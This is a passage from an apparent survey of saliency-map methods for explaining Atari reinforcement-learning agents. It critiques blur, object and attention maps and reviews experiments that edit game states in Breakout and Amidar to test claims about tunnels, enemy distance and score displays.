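Blurring the ball changes the logits by 0, −1.5 and +1, so its saliency score is ½ (0 + 2.25 + 1) = 1.625. The paddle gets the same score, although blurring the ball makes "right" the most likely action and blurring the paddle makes "left" nearly certain. Squaring the differences discards their direction. Blurring the score display raises every logit by 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same, but the map still shows a bright patch there.

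### Masking whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed entire objects instead of blurring small regions. They located the objects by template matching, in which a program slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and marks where it fits. They then painted over one object with the background colour to get a new frame s_o, and calculated

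w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

If the predicted reward is 10 with a ghost on the screen and 14 without it, the ghost's w is −4 and it counts as a "bad" object. If removing a pellet lowers the prediction from 10 to 9, the pellet's w is +1. Unlike the blur score, w has a sign and belongs to a recognisable object.

But the map can't show scenery that nobody chose to make a template for. Masking an object also removes the information about where it is. A network that responds to ghosts everywhere could therefore give the same w for a ghost in one corridor as a network that responds to ghosts only in that corridor.

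### Attention built into the network

Gradients, blurring and masking all probe a finished agent. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead trained agents whose design produces a map as they play. Convolutional and recurrent layers turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120 numbers, and the designers append 64 more numbers to both, which encode the cell's row and column. A second recurrent layer produces four queries at each step. For each query q, the network scores every cell's key K, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to add up the values V:

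A[i, j] = exp(q · K[i, j]) / Σ exp(q · K[i′, j′])

answer = Σ A[i, j] · V[i, j]

The weights A form the attention map. All the information that passes from the current screen to the action goes through these four sums.

Adding up the cells discards their order, so the designers had to append the position code. The code also lets them split each score q · K into a part from the cell's content and a part from its position. They coloured a location red where content dominated and blue where position did, with full colour when one contributed more than ten times as much as the other. Of the four methods, only this one separates a cell's content from its position. The separation is imperfect because convolutional layers can pick up some position from the edges of the image, and that would count as content.

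A fully blue patch can appear even when the agent isn't using a positional shortcut. In Enduro, a driving game, one query relied mainly on place and covered the road just ahead of the player's car. Mott and colleagues call this a trip-wire because the agent reacts when something crosses it. The trip-wire moved with the car, so the agent was using screen coordinates to track positions relative to the car.

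Mott and colleagues checked that the bright areas mattered to the agents' play. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's peak to zero and ran the agents again on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and performance did not degrade. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they also pasted an extra fish into the image at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and its submarine approached and fired. Because the fish was only in the image, it could not be destroyed, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is better evidence against memorised positions than any map because it tests what the agent does, but it is a single demonstration with one kind of object.

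In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a smaller change to the standard network, adding a module between the convolutions and the fully connected layer to multiply each cell's features by a learned weight. Their maps shaded each cell's whole patch of the screen in proportion to the cell's weight. The agents scored about as well as ordinary ones, but the maps were coarse because the patches are large. A version with smaller patches produced sharper maps but generally lower scores.

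Nikulin and colleagues also tried summing the weighted features over all cells, as Mott and colleagues do, but without appending a position code. Average scores fell in all six games, from 624 to 520 in Breakout and from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro. They suggest that the sum discards the positions of objects such as the ball and paddle. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Summing also cut the number of parameters to about a seventh, and Sokar and Castro reported gains from average pooling, though with a different learning method.

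Adding attention to a network changes the agent, which may then use the screen differently. Mott and colleagues applied the blur method to two Ms. Pac-Man agents and found that the ordinary agent's value estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended on paths that Ms. Pac-Man might take through the maze.

### Object, place or relation

A bright spot on a blur map shows that removing detail there, with everything else held fixed, changes the network's output, but not which property of the detail mattered. The three invented networks below play the toy game from the first section, in which a paddle that always starts at 40 has to catch a ball that lands at position b. Here the ball is at 60. Each network gives "right" a logit of 2, which drops to 0 if a blur hides an object the network relies on. The other logits never change.

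| Network | Logit for "right" | Score at ball | Score at paddle | Logit if the paddle starts at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the distance from paddle to ball | (b − p)/10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses the ball's place only | (b − 40)/10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses the ball's place, if a paddle is visible anywhere | (b − 40)/10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the paddle is dark in a saliency map, the network ignores it. But a network that uses the distance between the paddle and the ball has the same map as one that only needs a paddle somewhere on the screen. Only the distance network responds correctly when the paddle starts directly under the ball. A sharper map would not distinguish the two networks, so telling them apart requires moving the paddle.

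Dark areas of a saliency map are ambiguous too. Blurring a uniformly black region of the frame leaves it black, so its score is zero even if the agent acts on the fact that the region is empty. Mott and colleagues make this objection to perturbation maps in general. Memory is another problem, because the blur affects only the newest frame and a recurrent network can carry the ball's position over from earlier ones. Greydanus and colleagues found that the ball was almost dark on the map while their Pong agent lined up its winning shot, which could mean that the agent did not need the ball or that it already had the ball's path in memory. In a separate test, they reduced the values in the agent's memory by 1 per cent and saw the largest effect just before the ball met the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

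Atrey and colleagues class blurring as a distortion because it changes pixels without changing the game state. The game could not have produced the blurred image, so the network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network handles real frames. Moving the ball within the game and rendering a new frame avoids this problem.

Researchers can still use saliency maps to form hypotheses about position. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears dots from the corridors, which changes how they look. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that several partly trained agents seemed to respond to the corridors and not to the Pac-Man figure or the ghosts. They proposed that the agents used the cleared corridors as a stand-in for Pac-Man's location. The map is consistent with this, but confirming it would require changing the corridors and the figure separately.

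### Hint pixels and human viewers

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a known shortcut by adding one to the game frames. They placed a row of pixels, one per action, at the top of every frame and lit the pixel for the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents by supervised learning to predict the expert's policy. These agents could succeed by reading this hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to use the game itself.

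Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The researchers could not distinguish the agents that had learned to copy the hint pixels from the other agents by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that copied them.

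The hint is literally a positional shortcut, because the position of the lit pixel determines the action. It is easy to find because it sits alone at the top of the screen and has no role in the game. A saliency map would highlight the ball whether the agent used a shortcut based on the ball's position or a sound strategy. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only in the case with the hint, which they had inserted themselves.

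The researchers then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to watch a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students judged which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Can't tell | Hint-reading agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency map | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

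After the students saw the saliency maps, the number who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. They were also asked which visual information each agent mainly used. For the hint-reading agent, 67.7 per cent named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing, because every student saw the plain videos first, and 13 of the 31 still did not choose the control agent when they had the maps.

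In a harder task, Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants clips from Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before an important move, and asked what the agent would do next. One group then saw three screenshots and the other saw three object saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The maps helped in some scenes. In one, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets. In another scene, the screenshot group did better.

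These results fit what the maps can show. A viewer can see from a map that an agent depends on a strange object at the edge of the screen, but predicting the agent's move requires knowing how it combines information about the objects, which the map does not show.

### How researchers have used the maps

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how often researchers had tested such guesses. They found that 11 of 90 papers citing one of the four methods used saliency maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games.

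| Type of map | Claims | Proposed an explanation of behaviour | Had further experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur or other perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright area, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Several of these explanations concerned strategy, including the popular interpretation that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. Some were unfalsifiable. Atrey and colleagues quote the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and ask what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood.

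Two of the three claims with further experiments concerned memorised positions. Both came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, who changed the game layouts to get evidence that the maps could not provide. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised where Pac-Man had been, so they added a pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent kept to its old path and left the pellet. In Space Invaders, their agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked against the triangle of ships that usually remained. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

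Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in a form that an experiment can refute: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. For Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to represent a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle so that the ball flies towards the tunnel. An experimenter can then change the bricks and check whether the map and the behaviour change as predicted.

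### Testing the maps themselves

A map can also misrepresent which pixels matter to the network. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five methods on DQN agents for Pac-Man (their name for Ms. Pac-Man), Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 frames per game. The five included the blur method and occlusion, which covers square patches with a solid colour and measures the change for the chosen action only.

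The sanity check replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map stays the same when the weights become random, it cannot depend on their learned values. Most of the methods passed, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the action.

Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the scoring formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action's output, instead of all the outputs, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. They think the original formula picks up a general disturbance across the output layer. In the earlier table's invented score display, for example, every output rises but the chosen action stays the same. This matters a good deal in a DQN agent, because each output includes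 the value of the current situation as well as the merit of one action.

Their second test hides the whole frame and then uncovers its 7,056 pixels 84 at a time, in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The table shows the average area when the output is the predicted reward, with the frame hidden behind either black pixels or random noise.

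| Game | Blur, black | Occlusion, black | Random order, black | Blur, noise | Occlusion, noise | Random order, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | 3.04 | 3.16 | 2.13 | −1.01 | −0.72 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 0.58 | 5.65 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.56 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.10 |

Occlusion did well when the test covered the frame with black, the colour occlusion had also used to make its maps. When the test used noise instead, occlusion did worse than a random order in Pac-Man and Frostbite. The blur method beat a random order in all four games with black but in only two with noise, and the results varied widely from frame to frame. Huber and colleagues found no method that performed well in every version of the test.

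They also measured an action's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds that of the situation as a whole. SARFA, a method designed to isolate effects on the chosen action, did best on this measure with black. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. A highlighted score display may therefore show only that the agent uses the score to predict future reward, not to choose a move.

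A saliency map can be faithful to the network without showing whether the network uses position. The insertion test ranks pixels in ordinary frames, where every object is in a usual place, so even a perfect result would not distinguish a network that uses distance from one that only needs the paddle to be visible.

Some researchers compare the maps with where people look. Nikulin and colleagues did so with eye-tracking data from five games, and no model was consistently best. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison in which the maps of PPO agents became more similar to human gaze as training improved the agents' scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such comparisons can help explain an agent's failures. But they are weak evidence about position. In Breakout, for example, people watch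 the ball, and an agent with a shortcut based on the ball's usual locations would depend on the same pixels.

*Attention Trajectories* also argues that earlier work lacked systematic, quantitative analysis. It follows agents through training with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output's score back through the network's layers and divides it among the input pixels. Researchers can then compare many agents over time, but the result is still a distribution of importance over pixels.

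Maier and colleagues argue that the field needs a system whose workings are fully known, so that explanations can be checked against them. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program, and its memory and screen output exactly matched those of a reference emulator on all 64 games tested. Researchers can therefore compare a gradient map with the actual chain of events inside the console. The first demonstration traces the joystick's effect on the picture. It examines only the console, so it does not explain why a trained agent moves the joystick.

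## Moving objects under a saliency map: Breakout and Amidar

The tunnel in Breakout is probably the best-known strategy that researchers have attributed to an Atari agent. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained the enlarged DQN on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research blog post from February of that year, describes a far-sighted strategy in Breakout in which the agent first dug a tunnel at one end of the wall, and the ball then knocked out bricks from behind.

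It is harder to establish why the agent dug there. It may have learned to recognise a partly finished gap and steer the ball into it, wherever the gap is. Or it may return most balls to the same part of the wall, removing brick after brick until a tunnel forms, even if the network has no representation of tunnels. The two habits can look the same in the ordinary game, so telling them apart requires moving the gap.

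### What the maps seemed to show

Greydanus and colleagues looked for the strategy in the blur maps of an A3C agent. The agent seemed to enter and leave what they call a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, whereas they had expected possible tunnel sites to light up early in the game and stay lit. In their example, the map for the value estimate is fairly dark at first. Twenty frames later it is bright at the far left of the wall, and it stays bright there for the next 70 frames.

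They also compared copies of the agent saved every ten million frames of training. Over training, the value estimate came to depend on the upper left corner of the screen, while the policy came to depend on the ball and the paddle. This split weakens the case that the agent aims at the tunnel. The value estimate predicts reward and does not choose actions, so a network can predict that a gap on the left will soon bring points without steering the ball towards it. But the two outputs share most of their layers, so information about the gap was probably available to the policy too.

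Nikulin and colleagues interpreted the attention maps of their Breakout agents in both ways. One agent's attention moved to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and they took this as a sign that the agent treated it as a good target. They suspected that another agent had no concept of digging and just struck wherever it had struck before. Atrey and colleagues include these claims in their survey.

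The stronger interpretation still appears in the 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, which says that an agent making a tunnel attends to the top of the wall, where its future rewards lie. The survey also points out that a saliency map explains a decision by the current state alone and leaves out other causes, such as the agent's plan or goal. Digging a tunnel on purpose would be such a plan, so a saliency map would leave it out.

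### Editing the game instead of the picture

Moving a tunnel in Breakout requires changing the game's state. This is difficult in the standard emulator because the game's variables are stored unlabelled in the console's memory. Toybox, which Foley and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the problem by rewriting Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch. A researcher can pause these versions at any moment, export the game state, change it and resume play. Removing a brick or moving an enemy takes a few lines of code.

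Toybox's games are close but not exact copies of the Atari games, since the original source code is unavailable and nobody has written a full specification of the games. In a longer 2019 paper, also titled *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues checked the copies by training ten agents with each of three algorithms. The agents' scores and rankings were similar in Toybox and in the emulator, except that the Space Invaders scores were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

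An experimenter who edits the game state also intervenes one step earlier than one who blurs the image. The state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's output, and the output determines the action. A blur changes the pixels but leaves the state alone, as did the extra fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest. After an edit to the state, the game draws the new scene itself and continues from it. This difference matters more when the agent has to keep playing. It is small for a still frame of Breakout, and Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter could make the same brick shifts by repainting pixels.

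They sort interventions into three classes according to what changes.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Meaning of the scene | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

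The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes others, like a thick finger pressing two keys.

How an edit is classified depends on which concepts the experimenter cares about. Shifting the whole Breakout wall, including its tunnel, ten pixels to the right preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall", but it changes the gap's distance from the ball and from the side wall. The shift is therefore a fat-hand intervention when the claim is about how easily the agent can get the ball through the gap.

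The template that Atrey and colleagues recommend for testable claims has three parts:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

For the tunnel claim, X is the bricks, R is the network's representation of a partly complete tunnel, and B is steering the ball towards it. A trained network's weights no longer change, so whatever R it has is fixed. If R does represent tunnels, the saliency on a tunnel should stay much the same under edits that preserve the tunnel. An object's saliency here is the average saliency over a box drawn around it.

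This prediction tests the step from X to R but not B, because an experimenter can compute the saliency map of an edited frame without letting the agent make another move.

### Shifting and mirroring the wall

Atrey and colleagues presented the test at the ICLR conference in 2020. Their agent used the Nature-CNN and no recurrent layer. They trained it with A2C for 40 million steps, using the default settings of a public code library. The test began from a frame in which the wall had a tunnel, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map, and the paddle was on the right. They then made these changes:

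1. They shifted the bricks sideways by various distances and left the ball and paddle alone. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.
2. They mirrored the brick pattern from left to right, again leaving the ball and paddle. The bright patch did not carry over to the mirrored tunnel with the same shape and strength.
3. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and the paddle to the far left. In one version they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which keeps the distances between them. The original saliency still did not reappear in mirror image.

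Each of these edits removes a possible explanation. The next table sets out what three simple accounts predict for the saliency on the tunnel.

| Saliency depends on | Bricks shifted | Bricks mirrored | Bricks, ball and paddle mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tunnel being present anywhere | Same | Same, on the other side | Same, on the other side |
| The tunnel's position relative to ball and paddle | Changes | Changes | Same, on the other side |
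| The tunnel's place on the screen | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Observed | Changed | Changed | Changed |

Only dependence on location is consistent with all three results. Atrey and colleagues conclude that "tunnel formation and salience appear to be confounded by location", and that, at the least, both depend heavily on it. Confounding here means that location is a common factor that makes the two occur together. The agent tends to open its tunnels in one part of the wall, and its output is also sensitive to that part of the screen, so a viewer sees a tunnel form and then sees the saliency map highlight it.

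The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which consists of example maps and plots that start from a single original frame. The paper gives no effect sizes or significance tests for Breakout, and the statistical tables in its appendices cover only Amidar. A reader can't tell how much the saliency weakened per pixel of shift, or whether the same would happen with frames from other stages of the game.

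The shifted bricks lined up with the network's sampling grid in an unfamiliar way, which could explain some of the change. But the alignments repeat every eight network pixels in both directions, so they don't explain well why saliency fell on one side and rose on the other. The mirror test has a similar weakness, because mirrored bricks are a new pattern to the network. If the network treated the original and its mirror image differently, it would still be depending on how things usually look, but not necessarily on a rule about where tunnels are.

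### When a moved tunnel is worth less

A more serious objection, at least where the map shows the value estimate, is that a tunnel in a new place may really have a different value, in which case an accurate network should respond to it differently. The size of the effect is easy to underestimate because the blur score is half the square of the change in the value estimate.

In an invented example, the value estimate is 12 with the tunnel in its usual place, and blurring the tunnel lowers it to 10. The saliency score is ½ × 2² = 2. After the shift, the ball is less likely to reach the tunnel, so the tunnel adds only 0.5 to the value estimate and the score is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Because the score falls to a sixteenth when the tunnel's contribution falls to a quarter, a saliency map of this network would make it look as if the tunnel had almost stopped mattering.

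This objection applies to the sideways shifts, because a gap that moves towards a side wall or away from the ball could be harder to hit even for a player with perfect aim. It applies much less to the full mirror image, because left and right are nearly interchangeable in Breakout. For a player who aims equally well everywhere, a tunnel mirrored along with the ball and paddle is worth the same as the original.

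The mirrored tunnel may be worth less to this particular agent, because a value estimate predicts the reward that the agent will collect with its own policy. If the agent handles the left side of the wall better than the right, an accurate value estimate has to be asymmetric too. Even so, an agent that can exploit a tunnel on only one side doesn't aim at tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues claim only that the mirrored maps show that the popular hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels.

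### Where the agents sent the ball

The saliency test does not measure the agent's behaviour. Even if the map changes when the tunnel moves, the agent might still steer the ball into the tunnel at its new position, perhaps using a different part of the network. *TOYBOX* had already included a version of the test that measures behaviour in 2018.

Foley and colleagues trained two Breakout agents with PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. The agents averaged 407 and 777 points out of a possible 864. For every brick in the wall, they set up a board with all the other bricks in its column removed, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel. The agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. They ran 30 trials per board. The median number of steps before the last brick in the column disappeared ranged from 17 to 400.

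If the agents exploited tunnels wherever they found them, they should finish a tunnel quickly in any column. They might take longer to hit a brick at the top of a narrow shaft than one at the bottom, but their times should be roughly the same on the left and right. Instead, the agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and the agent trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. Both sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. The researchers rejected the hypothesis and concluded that each agent was good at making one specific tunnel.

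In the 2019 paper, Tosch and colleagues found that a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps cleared one central column very quickly. It took somewhat longer to clear the column to the left of that one and some bricks in the upper left. The remaining bricks all took about equally long.

In another of the 2018 tests, Foley and colleagues left a single brick on the board and timed how long the agents took to remove it. Some bricks took about 20 steps and others 400, again without left-right symmetry. They suspect that the agents' aim had improved unevenly across the wall, and suggest checking whether the slow bricks were rarely the last ones left in training. They also consider that an agent might have memorised a sequence of actions, or might have learned only to keep the ball in play. Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same agents returned balls launched at many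 angles that they may never have met in training. An agent that has learned to keep the ball in play and has a habitual return shot would fit most of these results.

The agents mostly ignored tunnels that were one brick from completion, which is evidence against the claim that strong agents seek out tunnels because so many points lie behind them. This is better evidence than a change in a saliency map, but it covers only two agents, both trained with the same algorithm. The agents may still have been able to aim at the prepared column. Most of the wall was still standing, so they could score by hitting other bricks and had no need to hurry there.

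### One agent for a claim about many

The tunnel claim was first made about a DQN agent, but the saliency evidence for it came from a recurrent A3C agent. The saliency test used a feed-forward A2C agent, and the behavioural test used a PPO agent. Nobody has reported both tests on the same agent, and other groups do not seem to have repeated the brick shifts.

Atrey and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They call their choice of agent arbitrary and say they offer a method for testing explanations, not a general explanation of Breakout agents. They add that the method does not depend on the network's design, but would work badly for repeated edits on a recurrent agent, whose memory can carry over information from before the edit. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means the agent with the "tunneling mode" would need a modified test, such as giving the network's memory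 time to update after the bricks move.

The training algorithm especially affects how much saliency falls on the bricks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares ten agents for each of four algorithms on the same network design, adding up the saliency on each kind of object. The algorithms are A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a spread of possible rewards. In Breakout, all four kinds of agent at first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. They later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60 per cent of the total saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent in the A2C and PPO agents.

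A behavioural check agreed with the maps. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents scored about as well as before. This check does not measure dependence on location, because the bricks stay in place, and the study treats all the bricks as one object, which hides any special role for a gap. The check does show that results from A2C or PPO may not carry over to DQN, the algorithm behind the original claim. A DQN agent that depends so heavily on the wall might track gaps in it better than the A2C agent did, but it might equally be more fragile when the wall moves.

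### Measuring the map and the aim together

An experiment that moved the tunnel and followed the ball would settle most of this. The experimenter would save a few hundred states from an agent's ordinary games, each shortly before the paddle returns the ball. In each state, Toybox would redraw the wall with a gap in a chosen column c, and again with that column whole and the same number of bricks missing elsewhere. The agent would then play on until the ball next reached the wall. The useful quantity is the difference that the gap makes:

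aim(c) = P(ball reaches column c | gap at c) − P(ball reaches column c | no gap at c)

With invented numbers, three kinds of agent would look like this:

| Agent | Column | With gap | Without gap | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards any gap | Far left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| | Far right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Always returns the ball to the left | Far left | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| | Far right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
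| Steers towards gaps on the left only | Far left | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| | Far right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent that always returns the ball to the left would dig a tunnel in a normal game, but its aim is zero everywhere because it sends the ball left whether or not there is a gap. The agent that steers only towards gaps on the left has a tunnel strategy that works in one part of the screen, which is a positional shortcut. Comparing the hit rates with and without the gap distinguishes the two agents, whereas the time taken to finish a tunnel depends on both aim and the habit of hitting the ball to one side.

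The experimenter would also compute the saliency on each gap and estimate the gap's value by letting the agent play on many times and averaging the discounted reward. If saliency followed a gap's value but not the agent's aim, the bright patch in the earlier maps would reflect a prediction of points. If saliency changed with location while both aim and value stayed constant, the change would be an artifact of the saliency map. The experimenter would have to test the same states on agents trained with several algorithms, and on several agents per algorithm, since the two PPO agents already favoured different parts of the wall.

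### Enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also tested a relational claim in Amidar. From the saliency maps, they had the impression that enemies became salient when close to the player. Stated in the template, the claim is that enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it, which results in successful avoidance. If this is right, an enemy's saliency should fall as its distance from the player grows.

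They first checked whether an enemy's saliency varied with its distance from the player in ordinary play. Over 1,000 frames of a game, they recorded each of the five enemies' saliency and Manhattan distance from the player (the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap). They then edited the game at each step, moving the salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The table gives the results for object saliency. The slope is the change in saliency per unit of distance, and r is the correlation.

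| Enemy | Observed slope | Observed r | Observed p | Slope after moving | r after moving | p after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | < 0.001 | −0.008 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | < 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.033 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

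The slopes are close to zero in both conditions, and none of the slopes after moving differs reliably from zero. The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably an error. With 1,000 frames, a correlation that large would have a very small p-value, while −0.030 would give the printed p-value of 0.35. Enemy 4 did become somewhat more salient when it was near, and enemy 3 somewhat less.

The paper states that there is no correlation, but its appendix shows one for the blur maps. In ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 and p-values far below 0.001. Distance explains only 4 to 10 per cent of the variation, but the pattern the researchers had noticed by eye was real. After they moved the enemies, four of the five correlations could have been due to chance. The exception was enemy 1 (r = −0.126, p = 0.01). This enemy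 was salient more often than the others and so supplied the most data, which makes its correlation harder to dismiss, although one p-value that low is not very surprising among five tests.

For the gradient maps, the appendix lists the slope, correlation and p-value as zero for every moved enemy. A correlation of zero should give a p-value of one, so these entries provide little evidence. The evidence against the distance hypothesis is therefore good for object saliency but inconclusive for the blur maps.

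Ignoring distance may also be a sound strategy for a network. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the original Amidar that its enemies travel in fixed loops, and they programmed the standard Toybox enemies to follow a list of positions. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it jumps to the next position on the list when play resumes. When enemies follow fixed paths, an agent can survive by being in the right corridor at the right time, without working out how far away anything is. Tests by Tosch and colleagues with enemies that move in other ways suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

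Moving an enemy towards the player also changes its place on the screen as well as its distance from the player. If its saliency had risen, the network might have been responding to the new corridor rather than the shorter distance. Moving the player and enemy together to an equivalent stretch of track would change their place but keep the distance between them the same. Atrey and colleagues did not include this comparison in Amidar, though the mirrored ball, paddle and tunnel served a similar purpose in Breakout.

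### The displayed score in Amidar

In the Amidar saliency maps, the score display was, surprisingly, often as bright as the figure that marks the player's position. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might associate a rising score with more reward to come. Or, because the game always unfolds in the same way, the agent might use the score as an index into a memorised route, for example turning left at 57 points and going up at 63. It could then work out its position on the board from the score and would hardly need to look for the player. They tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score as a guide for crossing the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

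They changed the displayed score in four ways and let the agent play, so this time they measured behaviour as well as saliency. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change. The last three columns of the table give, for three kinds of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to the unedited game. The appendix has no gradient figure for the score that keeps returning to zero.

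| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Jumps to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Stays at one number from 0 to 200 all game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes altered the reward over time, to different degrees and usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency on the score display changed over time almost as it did in the unedited game, so a viewer with only the maps could not have told which agent was playing badly. Atrey and colleagues say that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that the same map is compatible with quite different play.

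The main text calls the object saliency correlations insignificant in all but one case, while the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest in the table accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Part of the positive correlation may come from how the researchers handled deaths. After a death, they held the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, so an early death lowers both.

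The drops in reward are good evidence that the digits affect the agent's play, but weaker evidence that it follows a memorised route. An agent that used the score to look up its next turn should also play badly when the score never changes or counts down from 3,000. Yet the paper links the degraded performance mainly to the score that keeps returning to zero and the one that jumps at random. Sudden changes in the digits may disturb the network's output even if the agent doesn't use the score to choose its turns. To test whether it does, an experimenter could show the agent the score from a later point on its usual route and check whether it makes the turn that belongs there.

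Score displays influence agents more in some games than in others. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks in Breakout had no measurable effect on any of the four kinds of agent. That result doesn't show what would happen if the digits were wrong. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor had raised that concern in 2016, in a claim that Atrey and colleagues list in their survey. The second wall of bricks looks just like the first except for the score, so an agent that had overfitted to the score's pixels might play it badly. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that never receives those pixels, which would show whether it can learn the game without them.

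## Moving objects and measuring the score

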